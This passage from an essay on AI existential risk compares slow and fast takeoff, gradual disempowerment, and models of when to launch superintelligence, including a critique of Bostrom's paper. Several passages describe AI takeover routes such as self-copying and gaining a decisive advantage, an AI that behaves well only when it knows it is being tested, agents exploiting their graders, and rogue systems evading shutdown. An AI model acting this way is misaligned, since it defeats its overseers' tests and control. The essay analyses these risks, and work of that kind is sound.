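Krakovna also describes a real case in which researchers ran a program to evolve a circuit that produced a regular oscillation. The program instead evolved a makeshift radio that picked up the oscillation from nearby computers. This was harmless, and the researchers learned from it. A slower path would give people more chances to learn from such mistakes with weak systems, but the lessons would carry over only if strong systems have similar flaws.

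She doubts that AI would develop slowly enough for people to stay in control, even without an intelligence explosion. Universities and governments respond slowly, and might not keep up with AI that took months or even years to reach or pass human level. A general AI with internet access would also be hard to contain, because it could copy itself onto thousands of computers. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) expects a soft takeoff, but similarly argues that an AI no more intelligent than a human might be able to spread copies of itself and gain control of infrastructure.

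Alex Mennen (2017), in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, takes up Krakovna's argument and asks whether AI would first cause an intelligence explosion or gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to pursue its goals without effective human interference. An explosion begins when AI is sufficiently better than people at building AI, while a decisive advantage comes when it is sufficiently better at gaining power. If building AI were the harder task for a machine, AI could take over without an explosion. It might also refuse to build a more capable successor, because it couldn't be sure that the successor would share its goals.

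When Mennen wrote this, AI could not do much AI programming. It now writes most of Anthropic's code, so the order he describes looks less likely. But coming up with good research ideas may still prove harder than writing code.

Mennen thinks people would have a better chance against an AI that gained its advantage over them more slowly. The advantage would be smaller, so the AI's attempts to gain power would fail more often and containment would be more useful. People could also see the danger coming and might correct an AI that went wrong. But the slower pace might allow several AIs to gain this advantage at the same time, and people would have to deal with all of them.

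### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society without any AI seizing power. In their account, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. More importantly, these systems cannot run without people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers and officials. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, that dependence fades, and votes and purchases lose the influence it gave them.

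This could happen through the economy without anyone intending it. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI made the economy ten times larger while labour's share fell to 10 per cent, every $100 of income would become $1,000, and workers would get $100 of that instead of $60. They would be two-thirds richer but would direct only a tenth of the income instead of most of it. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment.

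With the same figures, people could also face absolute disempowerment, meaning they struggle to meet their basic needs. If land prices rise in step with total output, they increase tenfold while wages rise by two-thirds, making land six times as expensive relative to wages. AI companies could also outbid workers for energy and raw materials. Governments could share out the profits to prevent this, but people would then depend on political decisions for income they now earn by working.

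Competition drives the change, because a firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Students stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so employers have fewer skilled people to hire and turn to AI sooner. In culture, AI replaces people as artists and companions. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want, and AI may give it more ways to influence them. Companies can use their growing wealth to sway public opinion and the law, so the economy also puts pressure on the institutions that should correct it.

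Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop this. Making each AI obey its designers would not be enough, because the designers work for companies and governments that face the same competition. The researchers think the process could end in extinction, since keeping people alive takes resources that people might no longer control.

The danger might be hard to recognise in its early stages. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If assistants lead users to act against their own values, but the teams still outperform people without AI, important work could drift away from what people care about while humans still appear to be doing it.

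The best objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse. The society they describe slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which would be historically odd. People act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. In a bank run, customers who expect their bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, fear of losing power to AI could produce mass movements and new laws long before AI could replace most people.

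This is a good reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment is inevitable. But strikes and revolts have worked partly because rulers and employers needed the people who took part. Resistance has to succeed before AI can replace workers and soldiers, because they lose that leverage once it can. A slower path would give people more time to use their leverage, but it might also make each step so small that nobody organises against it. Jedlička's alternative would not be peaceful either, since he expects the approach of advanced AI to provoke major social conflict. He calls such a break in social life, caused by the expectation of a singularity, a "social singularity".

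A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* proposes corrigible AI, which lets people correct it, as a technical solution. Whether this works depends on who can correct the AI. If only its owner can, it protects the owner's power, and other people still have to hope that the owner needs them.

### Which risks depend on speed

A slower path helps most with dangers that people know how to handle but can't handle quickly. Factories would have time to make vaccines, and a company could test one model properly before building the next. A lead of a few months would also bring less military advantage.

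A slower path would help much less where the danger comes from a lack of knowledge or good intentions. If no one discovers how to tell an honest AI from one that is hiding its goals, twenty years of tests may be no more reassuring than two. A ruler who wants to replace disobedient officials with AI can do it slowly. The extra time helps only if people use it to find a way to detect hidden goals or to remove the ruler.

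A slower path would increase some risks. More groups would get access to dangerous AI while the leaders held back, which would make misuse and accidents harder to prevent. The world would also be exposed to its other dangers for longer. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for total existential risk implies a risk of about 7.4 per cent a century from causes other than AI. If that risk is spread evenly over the century, ten extra years would add about 0.8 percentage points to the chance of an existential catastrophe. At the present rate, about 620 million people would die in those years, some of whom superintelligence might have saved.

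## Which risk is greater when both are put into one model?

Waiting ten more years to launch superintelligence may make it less likely to go wrong, but it also leaves the world exposed to other dangers in the meantime. Several writers have modeled both effects together to find the best time to launch. Their answers range from "now" to "in many decades", mostly because they differ on which deaths to count.

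### The best year to launch

Damon Binder published a very simple model in 2021, which Bostrom calls minimalist. People in it can launch superintelligence in any year they choose. A successful launch removes every other existential danger, and a failed one causes extinction. Until then, humanity faces a constant background hazard h. The transition risk starts at p0 and falls at a steady rate g as safety research advances:

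p(t) = p0 × e^(−gt)

Humanity has to survive until year t and then launch successfully. The probability of both is

e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

One more year of waiting lowers the transition risk by about g × p. It costs about h × (1 − p), because a background catastrophe changes the outcome only if the launch would have succeeded. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the cost, so the best moment comes when they are equal:

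g × p = h × (1 − p), which gives p = h / (g + h)

If the transition risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, and the background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, the first year of waiting removes about one percentage point of transition risk and adds less than a tenth of a point of background risk. The best time to launch is after 46 years, when the transition risk has fallen to about 2 per cent. The total chance of catastrophe, including the background hazard during the wait, is then 6.4 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for launching at once.

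Never launching would avoid the final 2 per cent risk of launching, but the background risk would keep accumulating, passing 6.4 per cent after 66 years and 20 per cent after 223, and reaching 63 per cent after a thousand. With Ord's lower background risk of 3.5 per cent a century, the best wait is about 67 years, and the total risk is about 3 per cent.

*How do AI timelines affect existential risk* proposes that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks. Binder's equation shows that this rule is incomplete, because the effect of delay also depends on how fast the AI risk falls. The table keeps the starting AI risk at 20 per cent and the background hazard at 0.1 per cent a year.

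| Yearly fall in transition risk | Best wait | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 per cent or less | none | 20 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | 36 years | 19.7 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 79 years | 16 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 46 years | 6.4 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 18 years | 2.3 per cent |

In every row the AI risk starts far above the background risk, yet waiting barely helps in the second row and doesn't help at all in the first. Nobody knows which row describes the real world. It is also optimistic to assume that research will keep removing the same fraction of the risk for 46 years. If research could never bring the risk below 10 per cent, the best wait would be 14 years and the total risk would be about 11 per cent.

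Binder also noticed that a threatened government would use a larger h than humanity as a whole. If it sees a 1 per cent chance of its own destruction each year, it does best to launch when the transition risk falls to about 17 per cent. A safety discovery that cut the risk from 20 to 15 per cent would lead it to launch at once, so Binder concluded that spreading safety techniques might sometimes increase existential risk. On these figures, though, the government would have launched about four years later without the discovery, at a risk of 17 per cent. The discovery does harm only if somebody would have stopped the government in those four years, or if a more careful developer would have launched first.

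### Counting every death

Bostrom's 2026 paper uses almost the same equation, but it counts individual deaths from all causes. He objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette and prefers to compare it with heart surgery, with ordinary mortality as the disease.

He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching increases life expectancy when

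(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on the prize. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life also became twice as good. In general, launching beats never launching when

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

where m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after the launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after.

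The 97 per cent figure is a break-even point for people who must choose between now and never. It doesn't follow that they should accept such a risk if waiting would reduce it. Bostrom therefore moves on to timing, with a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year (1/40) until the launch. If safety work reduces the risk at rate g, the best launch point is

p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + g)

Since m1 is tiny, this is nearly Binder's formula with h set to 2.5 per cent. In the earlier example, the risk level at which launching is best rises from about 2 per cent to 32 per cent. The starting risk of 20 per cent is below that, so launching now is best in this model. The AI is no safer than before, and the 46-year wait disappears only because the model now includes ordinary deaths.

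With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, lengthening the life that success brings from 1,400 years to a million shortens the best wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1. Once the gain is very large, the best wait depends on the chance of living to receive it. Some readers complained that 1,400 years is an arbitrary number, and one thought that a million years would make immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. That is true if the only alternative is never launching, but not if the launch can be delayed.

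The death rate is a weaker part of the model. About 170,000 people die each day, which is roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population a year and less than a third of the model's 2.5 per cent. An average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but a constant rate places many deaths too early, because most people will die towards the end of that time. At 0.75 per cent, the best wait in the 20 per cent example is about ten and a half years instead of none. The true best wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. Even so, the model overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

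### Discounting and caution

The result also depends on how much people value distant years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Discounting at this rate lowers the break-even risk for choosing between launching now and never launching from 97 per cent to 44 per cent. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 72 per cent.

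Many people would also refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom allows for this with a utility function in which each extra year adds less value than the one before. At his main setting, which he takes from health economics research, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much. Someone with these preferences would accept the gamble only if the chance of winning were about 60 per cent or more.

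The table gives some of the best waits that Bostrom calculates. Each column keeps the assumptions of the columns to its left.

| Starting risk and yearly reduction | No discounting | 3 per cent discount rate | Life twice as good after launch | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent, falling 10 per cent | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
| 50 per cent, falling 1 per cent | none | 29.1 years | none | 4.4 years |
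| 50 per cent, falling 10 per cent | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80 per cent, falling 1 per cent | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |
| 80 per cent, falling 50 per cent | 4.6 years | 4.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.2 years |

When safety research makes rapid progress, the other assumptions hardly matter, because the risk soon falls whatever people value. When progress is slow, those assumptions can move the best launch date from now to 29 years from now, or back again. Discounting usually favours waiting, because it shrinks the value of the centuries of life that a launch might bring. But if life after a launch would be much better, discounting favours launching earlier, because impatient people want that better life sooner.

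Bostrom is right that most of these delays are modest, but the risks that remain at launch are large. People launch when the chance of extinction is still 47.9 per cent in the second row and 20.6 per cent in the third, which includes risk aversion.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research will probably speed up once researchers can study the system itself and use its abilities in their work. Bostrom expects progress to be very fast for a few months, quick for about a year, and then slower as researchers run out of tractable problems.

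In one scenario, the risk falls at 70 per cent a year for 0.3 years, 25 per cent for one year, 5 per cent for five years and 2 per cent after that. A starting risk of 20 per cent falls to about 14 per cent in the first stage and 10.5 per cent by the end of the second. Over the next five years it falls only to about 8 per cent. The best pause therefore ends with the second stage, after 1.3 years. It is also 1.3 years for a starting risk of 50 per cent, but 6.3 years for 80 per cent.

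People might also choose to reach this point sooner. If the technology is five years away and safety research removes 5 per cent of the risk in each of those years, the best plan is to build the system at once and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it, an approach Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch comes four and a half years earlier than it otherwise would, at a risk of about 10.5 per cent instead of 9.4.

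This plan works only if the pause happens. If competition made a pause impossible, developers who hurried would launch at a risk of 20 per cent, while those who took five years would launch at about 15.5 per cent. Bostrom observes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is only months long. A developer would need a lead of well over a year, or an agreement with its rivals, to complete the pause. The model also assumes that hurrying brings the same rapid gains in safety, but an intelligence explosion could leave researchers with a system they understand much less well.

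### Tests that might say "wait"

Bostrom also models a case in which, unlike in the earlier models, people don't know how dangerous the system is. The risk at the start of the pause is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, which averages 50 per cent. Developers test the system each time safety work has reduced its risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing catastrophe.

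With the starting probabilities, a single pass would lower the average risk estimate from 50 per cent to about 20 per cent, and a fail would raise it to about 80 per cent. A second pass after the first would lower it only to 12 per cent. Such tests are good at identifying terrible systems but poor at distinguishing a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk.

With tests, the best plan is to launch after good results and wait after bad ones, so there is no single best date. In the scenario with the 1.3-year pause, testing increases the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. These figures are higher than before because the starting risk is now unknown. In another scenario, testing shortens the wait by about two years and raises the risk slightly. This is still an improvement by the model's measure because people spend less time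 waiting for systems that were already fairly safe.

This conclusion depends mostly on two assumptions, that developers will act on a bad test result and that dangerous systems tend to fail tests. Bostrom acknowledges that the value of testing depends on the first. The second would not hold for an AI that behaved well only when it knew people were testing it. It would pass every time, and each pass would make its developers more confident in it.

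### Old and young, sick and healthy

An average hides large conflicts of interest between people with different life expectancies. With no discounting and a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch is now for someone who expects to live another ten years, in about nine years for someone with 40 years left, and in about fifteen for a child with 60 years left. If the world waited for the child's best date, the person with ten years left would have less than one chance in four of being alive for it.

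People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch than comfortable people do. Bostrom argues that this favours speed if society gives priority to the worst off, as prioritarian ethics recommends. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger, so their age does not favour waiting.

The best launch date also depends on how we value extra years for the old and the young. If those with the fewest years left count as the worst off, the old get priority and the launch should come sooner. But some people believe that about 70 years make a full life and that living much longer adds little. On that view, the best date would be much later, because an early launch could deprive the young of the full life that the old have already had. Bostrom replies that old age seems less worth extending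 because it brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

People may also care how the launch date affects others. A grandmother may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and they may prefer an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out, which is plausible as long as they concern only people already alive.

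### How a pause can go wrong

Real governments cannot simply choose a launch date, and Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless afterwards and make people less willing to pause when it would help. Regulators may demand paperwork that slows useful products without reducing the danger. An exemption for national security could push research into the military, where there is less outside scrutiny. If warnings go unheeded and nothing terrible happens, people may stop listening to those who gave them. He also lists the buildup of unused chips and methods, known as overhang.

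Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses its own lead to take one. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, but it increases the danger of bureaucracy and military secrecy. An international ban with good inspections might avoid secret national projects, but it could become permanent because the research would have nowhere left to continue. The system enforcing the ban could also become oppressive.

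A pause might also last forever without anybody deciding on it. People who dread a launch may postpone it a little each time the date arrives. Or those in charge may always be healthy and middle-aged, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades, and hand over to successors in the same position. Bostrom's basic model doesn't lead to endless delay, though one critic thought that running it again a year later would give the same result, a wait of three years. The launch point in the model is a fixed level of risk, so the remaining wait shrinks as long as safety research makes progress.

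Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But his list covers the drawbacks of pausing much more fully than those of hurrying. A campaign for speed could have side effects too, such as intensifying the international competition that he fears a campaign for a pause would provoke.

### Wealth, speed and survival

In *The AI dilemma*, Houlden (2024) explains an economic model by Charles Jones, whose earlier work on innovation underlies Ord's growth equation. In the model, society must decide in advance how long to leave AI on. While AI is on, the economy grows unusually fast, but there is a constant yearly risk of extinction. Once it is off, both the growth and the risk stop.

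The answer depends on how much people still gain from extra consumption when they are already rich. Suppose AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. If every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit, the best choice is to run AI for 40 years, which carries a 33 per cent risk of extinction and makes people 55 times richer if they survive. If the benefit of extra consumption falls off faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), the best choice is to run AI for only four and a half years, with a risk of about 4 per cent.

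Longer life justifies a greater risk of extinction than wealth does. With a coefficient of 2, even unlimited consumption would justify a risk of no more than 14 per cent, because rich people have little use for more goods. Doubling everyone's remaining years at today's level of consumption would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent. According to Bostrom, Jones likewise found that people would tolerate much more risk if AI also reduced mortality, so medicine is the main reason to accept the risk in both models.

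Neither model includes any way for faster progress to reduce existential risk itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model of wealth and safety spending already implied that faster growth could shorten the dangerous period, and he has since developed this idea with the economist Philip Trammell. They argue that if the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is, slowing down to improve long-term survival is a mistake. Suppose the dangerous stage of technology would last a century at today's speed, with a risk of 0.1 per cent a year. The total risk would be 9.5 per cent. At twice the speed, the stage would last 50 years and the total risk would be 4.9 per cent.

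*Differential technological development* reached a similar conclusion from a survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. In its simple model, speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce total exposure to the worst catastrophes, because the world would spend less time without AI's help. The case for speed depends on the assumption that faster progress would not make AI itself more dangerous, and the essay acknowledges the argument that it would.

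A small change to the example shows how much the result depends on the way the hazard changes with speed. Suppose that 0.08 percentage points of the yearly hazard stay the same at any speed, while the other 0.02 grow with the square of the speed because people make more mistakes when they hurry. The risk for the whole passage is still 9.5 per cent at today's speed, but it falls to 7.7 per cent at twice the speed, returns to 9.5 per cent at four times and reaches 19 per cent at ten times. Somewhat faster progress could then be safer than today's pace, even though an intelligence explosion would be far more dangerous. These numbers are invented, and no one has measured how the hazard changes with speed.

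### Future people

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view in his 2026 paper and leaves the impersonal view for later. He took the impersonal view in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, which he now summarises as showing that even very long delays can be best in theory if they reduce existential risk. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth as much as ten million of those years, so a 46-year delay would be a tiny loss by comparison.

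The same delay is terrible for people alive today, because more than two-thirds of them would die before the launch at the 2.5 per cent death rate in Bostrom's model. On the impersonal view, the chance of extinction outweighs even those deaths. Binder's model therefore fits the impersonal view when it uses an extinction hazard and the person-affecting view when it uses an individual's death rate.

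Few people hold either view in its pure form, and even a little concern for the future changes the answer. One reader suggested that people might give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all later generations. If the risk again starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, people who care only about their own lifespan should launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32 per cent and their life expectancy is 774 years. If they give up a tenth of that, they can wait almost 22 years, until the risk is 16 per cent. Their life expectancy is then 696 years, almost the same as the 700 they would get by launching at once.

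Near the best date, waiting longer does little harm to people alive today and halves the danger to everyone who might live after them.

### The dispute over Bostrom's paper

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says Bostrom has influenced his thinking about AI more than almost anyone else, but he finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He regards Bostrom's statement that he is only exploring the person-affecting view as a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom attribute the conclusions to the view rather than to himself. Häggström objects that Bostrom still chose to publish this analysis now and leave the impersonal one for a future that may never come.

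Bostrom answered similar complaints in an online discussion of the paper. He said he did not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thought it could be part of a more plausible morality, like one faction in a parliament. He added that governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations. Critics replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The critics are right about this, and the calculation with the sacrificed tenth shows that the difference matters.

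A related objection is that the paper leaves out much of what existing people want. Many hope that humanity will continue after them, or want to live in a world they can understand. Häggström suspects that most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He may be right, although people often answer differently once they are ill and a treatment is available. If he is right, a model that adds up years of life doesn't represent people's interests as they see them.

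He is also alarmed that immediate launch is sometimes optimal in the model at a 95 per cent risk of doom. This happens only when people don't discount the future and safety research makes no progress, so that waiting could never improve the odds. A policymaker who repeated the figure without those conditions would badly misrepresent the result. Quoting the 97 per cent threshold without its conditions would be just as misleading. Bostrom told another critic that he did not mean to show that such a risk is acceptable.

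That critic found a more troubling implication. Bostrom notes that the probability of doom could also stand for the fraction of people the launch kills. The model would then give the same score to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and to a plan that is certain to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would call the plan mass murder. Bostrom replies that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. That concern explains why the plan seems worse to them, but it also means expected years of life cannot settle what is permissible.

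Other readers pointed out that superintelligence could lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls it. If half of all failed launches led to 1,400 years of life as bad as present life is good, the 97 per cent threshold would fall to about 65 per cent. Others thought Bostrom should have estimated the chance that medicine will extend life without superintelligence. He assigns no probability to such a breakthrough, but he calculates that a much lower death rate before the launch would lengthen the best pause in the first scenario from 1.3 years to 6.3, given a starting risk of 50 per cent. In the online discussion he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, though he thought it had been slow so far.

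Häggström's last objection is about consent. He thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a gamble, though he accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, however good the odds. A long delay would also harm people who never agreed to it, especially the old and the sick, so a vote would have to offer more than a choice between launching and not launching. Häggström's greatest fear is that developers won't seek consent at all, because the executives who could launch superintelligence may read Bostrom's paper as permission.

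## What would the world look like if the singularity simply failed to happen?

Superintelligence might never arrive, even if nobody bans it and no war prevents it. Vinge spent most of his 2007 talk on such futures. He still expected a singularity within a few decades, but he was speaking in a series on long-term thinking, which he considered impractical if a singularity was coming. So he asked what the next 50,000 years might be like without one.

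### The Age of Failed Dreams

In Vinge's scenario, the singularity doesn't happen because people never learn to write the software. Companies start ever larger projects to use their ever faster computers, and some of these fail so badly that no amount of money can rescue them. Attempts at full automation fail worst. A bug in a fully automatic flight control system could send a dozen aircraft to the same point, whereas human controllers occasionally let two collide.

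In Vinge's scenario, the failures then spread to hardware. Manufacturers slow down for lack of customers, even though physics would have allowed further progress. Materials research stagnates too, partly because it relied on each new generation of computers. Data storage and other hardware with a simple, regular structure keep improving the longest. People end up with superb entertainment and enormous databases, but no software that makes good use of the data. Few are surprised when strong AI doesn't arrive, or when nanotechnology never produces machines that can assemble almost anything from molecules, though some aging enthusiasts are still asking where the singularity is in 2040.

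Vinge saw some comfort in a technological slowdown, because it might let people catch up. He cited "Edelson's law", which he credited to Steve Edelson and which holds that the number of important insights nobody is making grows exponentially. Vinge's explanation was that technology moves too fast for human minds. In an earlier talk to programmers, Vinge (2005) imagined them relieved to finally have time to do things right, but he expected them to spend that time digging through old code or reinventing the wheel.

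Most of these symptoms have not appeared. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, so demand for hardware has risen steeply. It also cites METR's finding that by February 2026 the best models succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take people 12 hours, up from tasks of about four minutes in March 2024. Language models are themselves programs that exploit huge collections of text.

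Two of Vinge's signs are still present. Nobody has built a general assembler, and air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century. But the old equipment seems to be due more to institutions that are hard to reform than to any limit on software. And the most alarming automation failure of 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face, happened because the agents could do more than their operators expected.

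Vinge's explanation has therefore aged badly, but the chain of events he described could still start at a different point. If investors lost confidence in AI, chip makers would lose their best customers and might slow down, even though the software had worked.

### Three long futures

Vinge illustrated the long run with graphs that plot world population against the power of the largest single energy sources, with both scales logarithmic and no time axis. According to the host's summary of Vinge's talk, the line begins with fewer than 100,000 people and 0.3 kilowatts. It passes a billion people and a megawatt in the age of steam, and reaches 13 gigawatts with modern power plants. The Black Death is barely visible at this scale.

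A Return to MADness takes its name from mutual assured destruction. Environmental stress pushes countries back into a nuclear standoff, and they go to war one "bad afternoon." On the graph, the line runs back across the top, because population collapses while destructive power is at its height. The survivors return to the Stone Age and slowly die out. Their extinction is the least convincing step, because Vinge's own graph starts with a Stone Age population of under 100,000, whose descendants number in the billions.

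In Vinge's Golden Age scenario, education leads the population to fall peacefully and settle at about three billion, with a high standard of living for everyone. Vinge thought people could change greatly within a generation, and that people with hope, information and good communication soon act more wisely than their leaders. Over thousands of years, both power and population rise a little, because people decide that a large happy population is better than a small one. He thought the species would probably still become something greater after 20,000 or 50,000 years, so even his best world without a singularity may only postpone one.

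He also wanted research into longer life. The elders of early human tribes, aged 35 to 65, may have helped everyone else with their experience, and healthy people aged 200 might do the same. They would also have a personal interest in the distant future because they could expect to live in it.

In Vinge's third future, the Wheel of Time, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers, without a final disaster or a lasting peace. Its heroes are archaeologists and people who salvage old software. Vinge admitted that we know almost nothing about how deep the falls would be or how long the recoveries would take. In his 2005 talk he described one possible cause, a failure of semiconductors. Almost every machine now contains a chip, and an electromagnetic pulse could disable huge numbers of them at once. He suggested encouraging hobbyists who build electronics without semiconductors, because they might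 save civilisation even though they would save few lives directly.

In his slides, Vinge calls the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age but doesn't rank it against A Return to MADness. According to the host's summary, he thought the Wheel of Time was the most probable of the three.

The Wheel of Time, a cycle in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers, would probably not last 50,000 years. Suppose civilisation falls once every thousand years and has a 95 per cent chance of recovering each time. The chance of fourteen recoveries in a row is slightly less than half, and the chance of fifty is about 8 per cent. Over a long enough period, the cycle ends in extinction too, unless people learn to prevent the falls or live in enough places to survive them.

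### AI that levels off

If AI levelled off in the next few years, it would be at a far higher level than Vinge imagined. The Government Office for Science describes five possible worlds in 2030, without estimating how likely each is. Progress slows in two of them, but in both AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in fields where answers are easy to check. It still struggles with original insights, open-ended tasks and retaining what it learns on the job. It speeds up AI research but can't do all of it.

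In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 because of limited computing power, flaws in current model designs and a shortage of data on specialised work. The AI market falls sharply that year. Many start-ups collapse and British firms invest less, but there is no recession. Companies use AI widely but give it little freedom, because it is not reliable enough, the law is unclear about who is liable and much of the public dislikes it. The economy hardly benefits. Software firms, customer service departments and accountants hire fewer junior staff, and people who lose their jobs often have to accept lower pay elsewhere. AI makes cyberattacks more common but also helps defenders find and repair weaknesses.

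In "Open Frontier", AI is just as capable, but war and trade restrictions have caused the slowdown by disrupting the chip supply. Models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones. Businesses can adapt them cheaply, so growth is stronger and layoffs reach middle managers. Criminals can also remove the safeguards and use AI to run hacking campaigns that last for weeks. Rogue systems occasionally escape their operators, gather resources and avoid being shut down.

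The Government Office for Science scores two scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, on a scale from 1 to 5. Both get a 1 for capability, but Slow Burn gets a 4 for security and Open Frontier a 2. We could therefore infer little about how dangerous AI is from a halt in progress, because the danger depends more on who can use AI and whether defenders keep up. People could also lose control of some AI systems in a world with no superintelligence.

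Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) tell a similar story in *Advanced AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. In "The Plateau", companies have used up the best text on the internet and cannot make good substitutes. They train agents by trial and error, using software called a verifier to grade each attempt. But every field needs its own verifier, and the agents often learn to exploit its flaws instead of mastering the task. Investors lose patience. In early 2027 the leading company bets on a last training run with five times the computing power of any public model.

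The story has two endings. In "A Bright Winter", the new model is only slightly better and AI shares crash, but existing products keep spreading. Cybercrime rises, large organisations defend themselves well, and nobody uses AI to create a new bioweapon. In "Decentralised Mayhem", the training run succeeds. Four months later a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and by December 2027 outsiders have broken its protections against misuse. Automated attacks then overwhelm small firms and local governments. Major powers ban publishing large models, but nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

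In the second ending, the trouble begins with a breakthrough, so "plateau" hardly describes it. But it shows how a slow period can lead governments to relax. In the story, European governments have come to rely on open models for public services, so they are unwilling to restrict them.

Some of the dates in The Plateau already look wrong. In the scenario, progress stalls and money runs short by late 2026, but at that time models were improving quickly and the leading companies' revenues were growing several times over each year. Agents do cheat their graders, as the scenario predicted, but they have still improved. The data shortage may just come later. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to fall behind after 2028, which is also when progress slows in Slow Burn.

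Neither set of scenarios describes a world where the singularity never happens, because they end in 2029 and 2030. The Government Office for Science adds a short outlook to 2040, in which AI's lasting economic effect might be as modest as that of 1990s computers and networks, or researchers might discover a new kind of model and surprise complacent institutions.

### AI that takes decades to spread

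AI could also keep improving but change the world slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread as electricity and other powerful technologies did, and they expect its effects to be profound. In a later reply to critics, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that people who became more sympathetic to the essay after a disappointing model release had misunderstood it, because they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep advancing rapidly.

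*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, sets out four steps between a discovery and its effect on society. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and finally organisations and laws change to suit the technology. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's set of slides on the essay, gives reasons for delay at each step. Researchers tend to work on the same few ideas. A model may be capable but too unreliable to sell, and users need time to learn what a product is good for. Firms then have to reorganise, and legislators have to agree on new rules.

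Slow adoption may also slow invention. Narayanan thinks AI has already learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing real work. Self-driving cars took decades partly because they had to gain experience on real roads without killing people.

The standard historical example is the electrification of factories, which O'Reilly retells from the economist Paul David's 1990 account. Owners first installed one giant electric motor where the steam engine had been, which changed little. The large gains came decades later, when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work.

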